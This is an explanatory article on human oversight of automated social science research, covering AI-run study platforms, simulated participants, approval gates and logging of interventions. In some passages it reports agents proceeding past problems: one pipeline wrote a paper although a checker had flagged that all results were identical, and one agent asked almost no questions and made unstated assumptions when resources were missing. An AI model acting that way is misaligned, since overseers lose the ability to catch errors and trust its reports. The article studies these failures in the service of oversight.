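# Human oversight of automated social science research

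## What an automated social science study is

An automated social science study is research on human behaviour in which AI agents carry out several stages in sequence, from the question or the design to the written report. In many of these studies, language models also take the place of human participants, answering the survey or playing the game. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have been building systems to run such studies since about 2024, and in 2026 several groups published platforms for other researchers to use.

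Most of the interest in automated studies comes from their low cost and speed. An experiment on people usually requires ethics approval, recruitment and payment, whereas Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) ran the simulated experiments in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* in minutes for a trivial sum. AI also reduces the researcher's own work. According to *The Science of Quantitative Social Science in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and Gubler, 2026), coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex offer to develop a design, review the literature, find data, run the analysis and write the paper. David Lazer, a political and computer scientist at Northeastern University, used AI to produce a 28-page paper in an hour, with a literature review, survey results and persuasive charts, according to the Chinese newspaper 科技日报 (*AI之于社会科学，是侵蚀还是重塑？*,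 2026). The same article reports that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* have risen 42% since the release of ChatGPT, and the journal's editors attribute most of that growth to AI.

All of this runs on a language model, a program that takes a text and assigns a probability, p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), to each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The program picks a likely token, appends it and repeats. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the words "Can you come". The next word is likely to be "home" and unlikely to be "bananas", but changing "come" to "eat" reverses the two. The text the program starts from is called the prompt. An agent is a language model inside software that gives it a memory, tools such as a statistics package, and a way to pass its output to other agents.

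### One study in four stages

Economists use the public goods game to study questions such as whether a leader's generous contribution leads followers to give more. Four players receive 10 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token in the pool returns 0.4 of a token to every player, including the one who gave it. A player who cares only about their own earnings therefore gives nothing. If all four give everything, each leaves with 16 tokens, compared with 10 if nobody gives. In the version with a leader, one player chooses first and the others see the amount before they choose.

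Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents as Social Scientists*, used S-Researcher, a platform they built at Renmin University of China, to study this question and whether the leader's intentions matter. The design stage begins when the researcher supplies the question and a short description of the scenario. One agent expands the description into a full protocol that specifies who the players are, what they see and how they interact. Another sets out the groups to compare, the number of repetitions and the statistical tests. A third writes the changes that distinguish one group from another. For the leader game, the agents designed six conditions, in which the leader gives 2, 5 or 8 tokens, either by choice or under compulsion.

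The treatment is what the experimenter varies on purpose, and a control group is a comparison group that does not receive it. *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) describes the standard case, in which some people read a text or watch a video about vaccines, others do not, and the researcher compares their opinions afterwards. The leader game has no group without a gift, so the 2-token gift is the natural baseline.

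S-Researcher then used simulated participants as the followers, 100 in each condition, and ran the experiment three times. A simulated participant is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a person would (also called a "silicon sample" or "synthetic respondent"). Each follower had a profile and a memory, saw what the leader had given and whether the leader had a choice, and decided how much to contribute. A simulated participant whose profile comes from one real person's earlier answers or interviews is called a digital twin.

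The simulation produces a record for every agent in every round, usually far too much to read. In the analysis stage, a planning agent picks the variables worth comparing, a statistical agent chooses among more than 40 methods and runs them, and a reviewing agent criticises the figures and tests until it has no further objections. The most important results are the effect size and its statistical significance. The effect size is how much difference the treatment makes. For example, if followers gave 6 tokens on average after a gift of 8 and 3 after a gift of 2, the effect would be 3 tokens. Statistical significance is judged by the p-value. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) defines this as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The model is usually that the treatment has no effect, and by convention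 a result is significant when p is below 0.05.

A statistically significant effect can still be tiny, because with a large enough sample almost any difference between two averages becomes significant. In studies with human participants, the budget limits the sample size. S-Researcher's simulation engine can run up to 100,000 agents at once, so a significant result among simulated followers is easy to get and therefore not very informative on its own.

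The last stage is the report. One agent prepares an outline, a second writes the sections and inserts the figures, and a third scores the draft from 0 to 5 on rigour, clarity, validation and writing. Sections that score too low go back for rewriting. As in the analysis, the critic is another language model unless a researcher steps in. S-Researcher allows interventions (changes a researcher makes to the study while it runs) in every module. For example, a researcher could rewrite the six conditions before any follower sees them.

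How a finished report can be used depends on whether the research behind it was confirmatory or exploratory. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis derived from a theory, from discovery-oriented or exploratory research, which searches a larger space of hypotheses for effects worth pursuing. In the leader game, the confirmatory hypothesis would be that average giving is higher after 8 tokens than after 2, and the researcher would have to commit to it beforehand. AI makes this order easy to fake. Lazer worries, according to 科技日报, that an agent can try dozens of analyses in minutes and work backwards to a plausible hypothesis, which a dishonest researcher then presents as the original aim.

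Identification means the assumptions under which a researcher can interpret an estimate as a causal effect. Suppose a researcher observes real groups and finds that generous leaders have generous followers. The followers' generosity may have influenced the leaders, or rich groups may give more overall. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, list both problems, reverse causality and uncontrolled confounding, among the identification failures of AI-run studies. An experiment avoids both by setting the leader's gift and assigning followers to it at random. When language models simulate the followers, however, random assignment identifies the gift's effect on the models. Interpreting this as an effect on people also requires assuming that people and models respond alike, which the experimental design does not establish.

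### Two substitutions

S-Researcher uses AI in place of both the researcher and the participants, two substitutions that discussions of "AI in social science" often fail to distinguish. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) makes a finer division into four roles that scientists imagine for AI. Three of them do researchers' work: the Oracle searches and summarises the literature, the Quant analyses data and the Arbiter judges studies. The fourth, the Surrogate, stands in for participants by generating data.

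A study can have either substitution without the other. In 1986 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked Canadians about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, and about 82% called it unfair or very unfair. People both designed and answered that survey. Horton and colleagues later put the same question to the language model GPT-4, beginning the prompt with a line such as "You are a socialist" or "You are a libertarian". They used six political outlooks and four new prices, from $16 to $100, and collected 100 answers for each combination, 2,400 in all. GPT-4 took the place of the human respondents, but the researchers planned the survey and analysed the answers themselves.

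The reverse arrangement, in which AI agents run studies on people, is newer. In *auto-psych*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built a system whose agents study why some sequences of coin flips look more random than others. The agents propose theories, choose the sequences that best tell the theories apart, write the web experiment, recruit people through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and fit the theories to the answers. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes another such system, for tasks in which people choose between two options based on several experts' ratings.

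| | People as participants | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | Kahneman's snow-shovel survey | The GPT-4 version by Horton and colleagues |
| AI agents as researcher | The coin-flip experiments of Prystawski and colleagues | The leader game of Wang and colleagues |

Some studies fit the table only loosely. Zhu and colleagues had agents analyse existing records, including a population register from Qing-dynasty China, so the data came from people but nobody recruited participants. Wang and colleagues repeated their leader game with human players after the simulation.

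The two substitutions go wrong in different ways. In the GPT-4 shovel survey, the doubt is about the respondents. All 100 answers were identical in about half of the combinations of outlook and price, which is hard to imagine of 100 people. In the coin-flip experiments the answers are real, so a sceptical reader would check whether the agents chose sensible comparisons and analysed them correctly. A study with both substitutions is open to both kinds of error, and readers can't tell from a flawless analysis whether the answers were realistic.

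### From simulated samples to research platforms

Automation began with simulated participants. Argyle and colleagues took the backgrounds of thousands of real respondents to American surveys, turned each into a first-person description ("Politically, I am a strong Republican"), and had the model GPT-3 continue the text with an answer. They called the result a silicon sample. Such a sample needs algorithmic fidelity, their term for how closely relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in the model match those in human groups. In one test, GPT-3 and human respondents each listed four words describing Republicans or Democrats, and other people guessed whether a human had written each list. They guessed "human" for 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. Based on this evidence, Argyle and colleagues recommended using silicon samples to explore hypotheses about American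 politics before running an expensive study of people.

Horton and colleagues brought the idea into economics. Economists have long reasoned about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who pursues given preferences rationally. A language model could similarly serve as *Homo silicus*, which a researcher gives money, information and preferences and then observes. On this view, a simulation is closer to economic theory than to data collection, so Horton and colleagues accept that its results still need confirmation in people. They see its most obvious use as piloting an experiment before paying to run it.

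*Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024) then combined the two substitutions in one early system. Given the phrase "two people bargaining over a mug", the system proposed possible causes of a deal, created buyers and sellers who differed on those causes, let them bargain and estimated the effects. It used GPT-4 throughout and followed an explicit diagram of causes as its plan. Deals became more likely as the seller's sentimental attachment to the mug fell. A researcher could edit any step, and Manning and colleagues did so for two of their four scenarios, but they claimed as their contribution a system that could run the whole process with no human input.

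By 2026 the emphasis had moved to human control. Wang and colleagues present S-Researcher as a collaborator whose user can change the work at every stage. *HLER* (2026) contrasts its design, which includes explicit human decisions in the workflow, with fully autonomous pipelines. In *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026), a system for economic theory, the researcher can override an automated objection only by recording a justification, and the work stops until the researcher has chosen an equilibrium concept, the rule that defines a stable outcome in the theory. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, turn published studies of people into programs that simulated participants can run, once a researcher has approved the reconstruction. S-Researcher lets a researcher step in, while the other three contain approval gates, steps that the study cannot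 pass until a researcher has decided.

### Two questions about trust

Letting researchers edit an automated study does not by itself show that human oversight makes the study more reliable, since a hurried researcher may change nothing or make it worse. Alizadeh, Margetts and colleagues consider the relevance of "AI scientist" systems to social science largely untested. The most direct evidence on oversight comes from Zhu and colleagues, who found critical failures in 72% of runs without oversight and 16% of runs under HLER. HLER adds human decisions, but it also replaces AI-written code with fixed procedures for data and estimation, so the difference cannot be attributed to the human decisions alone.

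So far, results from simulated participants have held for people in some studies but not in others. Miller reports that GPT-4's predictions for 476 experimental treatments correlated at 0.85 with the effects measured in people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites work on the European Social Survey in which the median correlation between simulated and actual country averages rose from −0.03 to 0.52 when the prompt named the country. Gupta's *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (2026) covers research finding that digital twins do not yet replicate the views of the individuals they model.

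The second question needs different evidence from the first. A careful researcher who reads the leader game's protocol, code and draft can establish that every follower saw the right gift and that the agents ran an appropriate test. But this reading can't show what people would have given, so Wang and colleagues recruited 120 people to find out.

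## How researchers can intervene in an automated study

A researcher could have rewritten S-Researcher's six conditions for the leader game, but the study would have gone ahead even if nobody had looked at them. Some other systems would have waited for someone to approve the design. In the most automated ones, nobody sees the design until the paper is ready. *Agon* (2026) reports that most developers call the human a supervisor or collaborator, but few define where a study needs human judgement and where that judgement is optional.

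Four arrangements cover most existing systems.

| Arrangement | What the researcher sees | What the researcher can change | If the researcher does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal only | The finished paper, sometimes with code and logs | The question beforehand, and the use of the result afterwards | The study runs to the end |
| Optional editing | The design, code, analysis and draft, for anyone who opens them | Any of these | The study runs to the end on the agents' choices |
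| Compulsory approval | A proposal or summary at each approval gate | Whether the proposal goes ahead, and often its content | The study stays at the gate |
| Steering at any time | The work in progress | The agents' instructions or plan while they work | The study continues, unless an agent stops to ask |

An economics example of the first arrangement is Autonomous Policy Evaluation, a University of Zurich project that *HLER* contrasts with its own design. The system finds a policy question, retrieves public data, writes the analysis code and drafts the paper. Language models then judge these papers against human-written ones in a tournament, so even the evaluation can run without a person.

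When approval is compulsory, the researcher's influence depends largely on the options available at each approval gate. The first version of HLER shows the researcher a set of candidate questions that have passed a feasibility screen. The researcher picks one or asks for a new round under different constraints, and at the end decides whether the paper is good enough to finalise. Some gates are less strict, as in *NORA* (2026), a system for spatial data science that lets a researcher adjust the pass mark or continue despite a failed review.

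Letting researchers steer a study at any time gives them the most freedom, but someone has to notice when to step in. One solution is to let an agent choose when to pause for the researcher. In the semi-autonomous mode of the system described in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026), an agent decides after each research cycle whether to continue. It pauses if the question can be read in several ways, if the possible next steps are incompatible, or if more work would add little. The system also has an autonomous mode with no checkpoints, which runs for up to 20 cycles by default.

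One system can let researchers intervene in several ways. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as a setting that an operator can adjust for each task or tool. Researchers can therefore compare levels of intervention while keeping the rest of the system fixed. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AutoResearchClaw*, using a 23-stage pipeline on 10 machine-learning topics. With no intervention, 2 of the 10 topics ended in a paper that scored at least 5 out of 10. The number of topics rose to 5 with three fixed gates and to 7 with input at six chosen points, but was only 5 with input at all 23 stages.

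Intervention helped in one study, which was meant to compare eight ways of testing a model on small samples. Without it, all eight methods returned the same zero result, and the pipeline wrote the paper even though a checker had flagged the problem. In the version with six intervention points, the input included an instruction to check that the methods gave different results, and they did.

No researcher took part in this experiment. Liu, Qiu and colleagues wrote the interventions in advance and inserted them at set stages. The results therefore indicate how much good advice helps at each stage, not whether a busy person would give it. The low score for input at every stage is also hard to interpret, because those runs received the same advice at the six important stages plus bare approvals. Liu, Qiu and colleagues think the approvals added noise, but with 10 topics, the low score could also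 be due to chance.

### Sorting feedback by type, granularity and phase

Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI systems for science should be studied together with the people who use them, as "human-agent systems". They sort human feedback along three dimensions taken from an earlier survey.

Feedback varies by type, granularity and phase. The type is evaluation, guidance or correction. Calling the leader game's design weak is evaluation, telling the agents to add a group without a leader is guidance, and changing 5 tokens to 4 in the protocol is correction. Feedback is coarse-grained when it gives a single verdict on a whole output and fine-grained when it concerns a particular step. The phase is before, during or after the agents' work. For example, a gate that accepts only yes or no collects coarse-grained evaluation during the work, while rewriting one condition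 is a fine-grained correction.

Emami and colleagues then group 19 systems in this scheme by the main channel through which feedback enters. Seven take feedback on the finished product, always as a coarse evaluation. Four take it between phases, four on the research plan, and four while the agents are running. Only three of the 19 rely mainly on corrections. Emami and colleagues chose the systems as representative examples, mostly from the natural sciences and machine learning, so the counts may not hold for the field as a whole. They do support the researchers' complaint that most systems use people to set goals and check results, and seldom to work on the research together with the agents.

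The scheme classifies the feedback a system can take but not whether the system waits for it, which is a gap for oversight. A system that pauses between phases until a researcher approves can fall into the same category as one that offers a comment box and continues without waiting.

The paper also reports a small experiment on whether agents ask for help when they need it. Emami and colleagues gave an agent running on GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, 10 tasks from the benchmark AstaBench, each going from an idea to a research report. In one condition, the agent could not ask questions. In another, it had a tool for asking the user, and its prompt explained the three dimensions and encouraged it to seek feedback. In the third, it also had instructions to ask before every action.

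| Condition | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No tool for asking | 0 | 0.39 |
| Tool and encouragement | 1 | 0.36 |
| Instruction to ask before every action | 92 | 0.24 |

Given the tool and encouraged to ask questions, the agent asked only one across all 10 tasks. It made assumptions instead, even when resources it needed were unavailable. When it was required to ask questions, 71% of them asked for an evaluation and only 4% asked for a correction.

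Nobody answered the agent's questions, so the falling scores don't show that human involvement makes research worse. The software replied to each question with an automatic prompt to continue, so the agent interrupted its work and got no information in return. The single question is a more useful result. Emami and colleagues point out that interruption during a run needs either constant monitoring or an agent that knows when to ask, and this agent did not know. Newer models may do better, and the test covered only 10 tasks.

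### What a user of S-Researcher can change

S-Researcher belongs mainly to the second arrangement and gives the user many controls, starting with the mode of reasoning. In induction, the agents simulate a situation without a theory and look for regularities. In deduction, they build each rival hypothesis into a different version of the simulation and compare the results with evidence. In abduction, they vary the possible causes of something unexplained, as in the leader game. An agent recommends deduction if there are competing theories and abduction if there is an unexplained observation, but the user can override it at any point. This choice matters because the mode determines how the groups differ. Under deduction, the followers in the leader game might have acted on different theories of cooperation instead of facing different leaders.

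The user can also edit the experimental design, upload configuration files to set up the simulation, and supply data. *YuLan-OneSim* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes further controls in the underlying simulation engine. If the scenario has gaps, an agent asks the user about them before writing the protocol. The user can then correct the protocol, the map of which actions trigger which others, the code and the simulated agents' attributes.

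While the simulation runs, the user can follow its measurements, change agents' profiles, broadcast information to all agents and talk to them. Intervening during an experiment can confound its results. Suppose a researcher broadcasts a reminder about fairness during the 8-token condition but forgets to during the 2-token condition. The reminder becomes a second treatment, so the difference between the groups no longer measures the effect of the gift alone.

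The modules also work separately. An economist who has already run a public goods game with people could skip the simulation and use only the analysis and report-writing modules. The user can provide an existing report as a model for the new report's style and structure.

The remaining control changes the simulated participants. S-Researcher has a training loop in which one component scores each simulated answer, another explains the score, a third rewrites the poor answers, and a fourth retrains the language model on the rewritten versions. Each component can run automatically or with a person involved. For example, an expert on cooperation could score and rewrite the followers' answers. This adds knowledge that the model lacks, but it can also add the researcher's expectations. A researcher who is convinced that generosity is contagious might train the followers to behave as if it were.

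Wang and colleagues do not measure how using these controls changes a study, because none of their experiments compares a study that a researcher edited with the same study left unedited. They test the software by removing components, time the simulator, and ask experts to rate reports that the system generated automatically. Their showcase for induction simulates how culture spreads between neighbours. It started from a research question and a short scenario description, and the agents designed the rest. In 2025 the same group said the engine's AI researcher could complete the research cycle "with minimal human input". The 2026 paper emphasises human control far more, but this showcase still demonstrates the earlier claim.

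The controls may well be useful. One could test this by giving a group of researchers the same research questions, switching the controls on for a random half of the group, and having experts compare the reports without knowing who had the controls.

### Why an optional control can go unused

A researcher may leave a control unused because the agents' work is good, but there are also reasons not to use it when the work is bad.

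A researcher who reads the protocol, the code and a sample of 600 followers' decisions loses much of the time that automation saved. It is also hard to know where to look. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), which discusses social scientists who describe a question and let agents do the rest, argues that the boundary between what to delegate and what to keep runs through every stage of research. In the leader game, an agent can safely compute the average contribution, but it takes judgement to decide whether a real player would see a forced gift of 8 tokens as generous. That question arises in the design, the analysis and the report, so a researcher can't supervise only one stage.

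The agents' output also doesn't look suspicious. The paper with eight identical results was complete, and its numbers were real measurements. A researcher who waits for an obvious error, or for the agent to ask for input, may miss the chance to intervene before the study ends.

Some systems request approval less often over time. AutoResearchClaw has a feature that pauses the work when the system's estimated uncertainty passes a threshold, and the threshold adapts to the researcher's past decisions. Stages that the researcher usually approves go ahead without a pause. This is sensible if the researcher reads the work carefully before approving it, but if the researcher approves it without reading, the system removes the checks that were already being neglected.

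Zhu and colleagues compare a gate in the software to preregistration, in which researchers commit to a hypothesis and an analysis before seeing the data. They argue that voluntary commitments are hard to sustain, but that avoiding the commitment takes effort when the software has a gate. A gate can't make anyone read carefully, though, and Zhu and colleagues did not observe how long people spent at theirs or what they looked at.

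### What a system must record

Readers need a way to check what oversight took place, because researchers may leave a control unused or treat a gate as a formality. The finished paper is of little help. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested this by having a language model audit machine-learning projects by two AI systems for four flaws, such as reporting only the best of many results. Half of the projects had the flaw in question, in some cases because the researchers had planted it. Given only the paper, the auditor was right 51.4% of the time, about the same as chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time, though it still wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without the flaw. A newer model would probably do better, but no auditor can find a discarded result in a paper that omits it. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals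 require complete logs and code for AI-generated papers.

Logs of this kind cover what the agents did. Checking oversight also requires a log of what the people did, and the best examples come from outside social science. In the system of Fei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MatHarness*, which carries out computational materials research, people can send the agents a message or approve or reject a proposal. They cannot edit files directly or steer the agents off the record, so every intervention enters the log. One project lasted several weeks and involved 13,679 uses of software tools by the agents and 16 human interventions:

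- 9 decisions at forks in the research or on problems the agents had escalated
- 3 local corrections
- 2 changes of direction
- 1 constraint on the method
- 1 initial specification

A tally like this shows how much oversight there was, but not how good it was, because it doesn't separate the proposals people accepted from those they turned down. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) goes further by listing each intervention with its content. For instance, when progress stalled, the researchers revised the brief to favour structural changes over fine-tuning. An entry like that lets a reader judge whether the intervention was reasonable and how much of the result to credit to the agent.

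The timing of an intervention matters as much as its content. For example, removing the 5-token conditions from the leader game is an ordinary design choice before the simulation, but it is selective reporting if the results are in and the 5-token groups spoil a neat pattern. The final protocol looks the same in both cases, so readers need dated versions and a stated reason to tell them apart. The record should also include what the researcher opened but left unchanged, so that readers can distinguish approval from neglect.

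HLER keeps part of such a record. It numbers drafts, logs every language model call and code execution, and records when a researcher refuses to approve publication. The economic theory system pAI-Econ-claude also records reasons, at least for overrides. Wang and colleagues describe no log of users' edits in S-Researcher, so a reader of one of its reports would have no obvious way to tell whether a researcher had reworked the design or never opened it.

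## Turning a research question into an experiment

The question "does a generous leader make followers give more?" does not specify who the followers are, how much the leader gives, how to measure the response or which groups to compare. In an automated study, agents make these choices before any simulated participant answers, and careful analysis afterwards cannot repair a bad choice. Manning and colleagues' system derives the experiment from a causal diagram. In S-Researcher, several agents in turn develop a written protocol, which the software converts into code.

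### A diagram that fixes the experiment

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that state how each effect depends on its causes. In a drawing, arrows run from causes to effects. A variable with no arrow pointing to it is exogenous: its value comes from outside the model, so an experimenter can set it. This is a model with three variables for two people bargaining over a mug:

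```
buyer's budget ───────────┐
                          ├──► deal or no deal
seller's minimum price ───┘
```

If each cause has a constant effect and the effects simply add up, the equation is:

chance of a deal = a + b₁ × budget + b₂ × minimum price

The experiment estimates b₁ and b₂, the change in the chance of a deal for each extra dollar of budget or minimum price. The system of Manning and colleagues gets there in seven steps:

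1. The researcher enters the scenario in words.
2. GPT-4 names the people involved, an outcome and its possible causes, and decides how to measure them. A deal counts as 1 if the two explicitly agree on a price and 0 otherwise.
3. The system creates the agents. Each cause becomes a line in an agent's description, such as the buyer's budget for the mug.
4. The system picks values for each cause and a speaking order from a menu of six. The full mug model also included the seller's sentimental attachment. Nine budgets, nine minimum prices and five degrees of attachment gave 405 combinations.
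5. The agents hold one conversation for each combination. After every statement, another language model judges whether the conversation should continue, and it always ends after 20 statements.
6. The system asks the agents prepared questions about the outcome.
7. The system fits the equation to the answers.

After the second step, the diagram determines most of the design, including which attributes the agents need, what has to vary and which equation to fit. Every budget occurs equally often with every minimum price, so the analysis can separate their effects.

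The diagram also prevents a common mistake in data analysis, which is treating an outcome as a cause. Manning and colleagues found that the buyer's budget and the seller's minimum price both affected the length of the mug conversations. They then reanalysed the same conversations as if they didn't know how the data arose, adding whether a deal was reached as another cause of length. The effects of budget and price shrank almost to nothing and were no longer statistically significant. A deal is a result of the budget and the price, so holding it constant distorts the estimates of their effects on anything else in the conversation.

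### What the four scenarios found

Manning and colleagues ran four scenarios, which together took about five hours and cost over $1,000. The system chose the causes for the mug and bail hearing scenarios, and the researchers chose them for the job interview and the auction.

| Scenario | Outcome | Combinations | Estimated effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a mug | Deal or no deal | 405 | +3.7 percentage points per dollar of budget; −3.5 per dollar of minimum price; −2.5 per step of attachment |
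| Bail hearing for a $50,000 tax fraud | Bail amount | 245 | +$522 per previous conviction; no clear effect of remorse or of the judge's caseload that day |
| Job interview with a lawyer | Hired or not | 80 | +75 percentage points for having passed the bar exam; no clear effect of height or of the interviewer's friendliness |
| Art auction with three bidders | Final price | 343 | +$0.35, +$0.29 and +$0.31 per dollar of each bidder's budget |

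The bail result is the weakest. The average bail was about $54,000, so a conviction raised it by only 1%. When the analysis let the causes modify one another's effects, convictions no longer had a significant effect of their own.

Manning and colleagues acknowledge that none of these findings is surprising, so GPT-4 might have been able to predict them without any simulation. To test this, they described each experiment to GPT-4 and asked it to predict the 12 effects. It correctly predicted the direction of 10 effects and whether the effect would be significant for 10. But the predicted effects were on average 13.2 times the size of those in the simulations, or 5.3 times without the worst prediction.

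They also asked GPT-4 to predict the final price of each auction, first without help and then with the causal model fitted to the other auctions. Auction theory served as a benchmark. In an open auction, bidding stops when the second-last bidder drops out, so the price should be close to the second-highest budget.

| Prediction from | Mean squared error | Typical error in dollars (square root) |
|---|---|---|
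| GPT-4 alone | 8,628 | 93 |
| GPT-4 with the fitted causal model | 1,505 | 39 |
| The fitted equation, calculated directly | 725 | 27 |
| Auction theory | 128 | 11 |

Giving GPT-4 the fitted equation cut its squared error by a factor of almost six. Manning and colleagues conclude that a language model contains more information than it can state when asked directly, and that simulation brings this information out. The prices had a standard deviation of about $62, so guessing the average every time would have been more accurate than GPT-4's unaided predictions. But even with the equation, GPT-4 was less accurate than the equation alone. The useful information was in the simulated auctions, and GPT-4 used it imperfectly.

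These figures come from the 2024 version of the paper. The summary of the version Manning and colleagues published in 2026 reports the same conclusions. A current model might predict the simulations much better than GPT-4 did. Either way, the test compares predictions with simulated auctions, so it doesn't measure how people would bid.

Auction theory predicted the price better than the causal model because it used a variable that the model lacked. The model contained the three bidders' budgets, and an extra dollar in any of them raised the price by about a third of a dollar, because each bidder's budget sets the price about a third of the time. When Manning and colleagues replaced the three budgets with the second-highest budget, the new model explained 97.7% of the variation in price. The mug model has a similar gap. A deal should depend mainly on whether the budget reaches the minimum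 price, which it does in 45 of the 81 price pairs, but the equation has no term for that. A causal model can give clean estimates for the causes in its diagram without revealing that a better one is missing. Manning and colleagues think their system could have found the second-highest budget if it had tried enough variables, but someone who knew auction theory would have started with it.

### From protocol to code in S-Researcher

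Once the mode of reasoning (induction, deduction or abduction) is set, S-Researcher's three design agents take over. The first writes a protocol in the ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details) format, a standard for documenting simulations with many agents. The protocol must also state how the simulated participants make their decisions.

The second agent, which sets up the groups and the statistical tests, also decides how to choose the random seeds. A seed is the number that starts the computer's random choices, so different seeds make an experiment's repetitions (replicates) differ. Wang and colleagues keep this design work separate from the simulation so that a complicated scenario doesn't distort the statistical design.

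The third agent applies the treatments by changing the profiles of the simulated participants. It can target every participant of one type or a percentage of those who meet some criterion. For a simple treatment, such as a gift of 8 tokens, it sets a value directly. For others, a language model rewrites the profile so that the new trait fits the rest of the description. But rewriting can also change parts of the profile that the experimenter wanted to keep constant. A follower rewritten as "more trusting" might also become more cheerful or better educated.

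The simulation engine then converts the protocol into a behaviour graph. Each node is an action by one type of agent, and each arrow is an event that triggers another action and carries information to it. For the leader game, the graph could look like this:

```
leader contributes
      │  amount; chosen or forced
      ▼
follower contributes
      │  amount
      ▼
experimenter multiplies and divides the pool
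```

Software checks that the graph is complete and consistent, and a language model checks that it makes sense. The engine then goes through the graph node by node and fills in a code template for each action. Finally, it compiles the program, tests its logic and repairs what fails.

Wang and colleagues tested this process on 50 scenarios from eight fields, including economics, law and psychology. Three experts rated the results on a five-point scale. The graphs scored close to 5.0 and the code about 4.2. Most errors in the code were logical, such as variables without a starting value, redundant conditions and text that the program parsed incorrectly.

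They also removed parts of the process to see which ones mattered. Code quality fell by 35.8% without the intermediate behaviour graph, by 22.4% without code repair, and by 19.4% without the graph check. Removing the graph check also lowered the quality of the graphs themselves by 27.1%. The behaviour graph therefore seems well worth having, and it is easier for the researcher to read than code.

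Wang and colleagues expect ordinary code-checking tools to catch most of the remaining errors. That is plausible for an error like a variable without a starting value, but parsing errors can be harder to notice. If a follower answers "I'll give 4 of my 10 tokens" and the program stores 10, the simulation continues and the number looks normal.

Another approach is to generate several designs and compare them. *From Script to Stage* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has a "screenwriter" agent draft several scripts, each with a goal, influencing factors, response variables, experimental settings and a storyline. A panel of language models scores the scripts out of 100, then compares the top four in pairs. It judges each pair in both orders because language models can favour whichever script they read first. The panel has to prefer experiments that show how well a mechanism explains something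 over those that only show that a simulation can run.

### Code that runs and measures the wrong thing

The job interview illustrates an error that no test of the code would find. Manning and colleagues chose the interviewer's friendliness as a possible cause, and the system represented it by telling the interviewer to use 2, 7, 12, 17 or 22 positive phrases. Since the two speakers alternated and the conversation ended after 20 statements, the interviewer had at most 10 turns to fit in 22 positive phrases. A person who talked like that would probably seem strange or insincere. The program ran correctly and found that the number of positive phrases had no effect, but this is weak evidence about the effect of friendliness.

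Experts who reviewed S-Researcher's finished studies rated them well for feasibility and relevance to the question, but lower for how accurately the simulated scene captured the real situation. One recurring criticism was that the studies had not fully translated key concepts into something measurable. A design can easily be feasible and relevant without being accurate, because agents can build almost any simulation that someone describes.

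### Piloting a questionnaire on simulated participants

Questionnaires have a similar problem when respondents understand a question differently from its author. Researchers usually look for such misreadings in a pilot, a small trial in which people answer the draft and explain how they understood it. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that runs such a pilot with simulated participants before a researcher pays for human ones.

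The tool creates 50 simulated participants from the population that the researcher wants to study. Each has a demographic profile and a short life story, which a language model writes without seeing the questionnaire. A few profiles are designed not to fit the answer options. For example, a 63-year-old tatami maker who learned the trade as an apprentice tests whether a question about education has an option for him. The participants answer one question at a time and reason in writing before they choose. A second model, the critic, looks through this reasoning for signs that the question is faulty and has to quote the participants as evidence. The researcher decides which criticisms to accept, and a third model rewrites the questions to address them.

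One draft survey asked how often people had encountered false or misleading information "created or substantially modified using AI" in the past 30 days. The answers were spread across the scale from "never" to "very often" and looked unremarkable, but the participants' reasoning showed that the question measured confidence in detecting AI more than exposure to such information. Participants who knew little about AI said they couldn't tell and chose "not sure", while those who knew a lot chose "often" because they expected to be good at spotting it. The revised version asks about information that respondents "suspected" had been created using AI.

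Hazra and colleagues argue that this method doesn't depend on how accurately the simulated participants represent people, because a question with several incompatible readings is defective no matter who produced them. This is a good reason to take seriously any misreading the tool finds, but it is not a reason to trust a question that passes, because real respondents may misread it in ways that a language model doesn't generate.

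They compared the tool with two alternatives on the full survey, which had 112 questions. The first was a human pilot, in which six people took the survey and were paid to criticise each question, but only two gave any criticism. The second was a language model that read the questionnaire and looked for faults without simulating anyone. Four of the researchers rated every criticism from 0 (wrong or irrelevant) to 3 (ignoring it could seriously compromise the results).

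| Source of criticism | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Simulated participants and critic | 2.44 |
| Language model reading the questionnaire | 2.31 |
| Human pilot | 1.53 |

The small difference between the two automated methods was not statistically significant. However, the simulation found 49 important errors that the plain reading missed, while the plain reading found 11 that the simulation missed. On the 14 questions that all three methods criticised, the simulation's criticisms also received higher ratings.

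This evidence is encouraging, but it probably overstates the benefit of simulating participants. The tool's critic runs on Claude Opus 4.8, while the plain reading used the older Opus 4.6, so the newer model may account for some of the 49 extra errors found. The raters had built the tool, and the survey belonged to one of their co-authors. The human pilot was also a weak comparison, since a trained interviewer would have learned more from six people than a comment box did. The comparison also does not show whether the revised questions produce better data.

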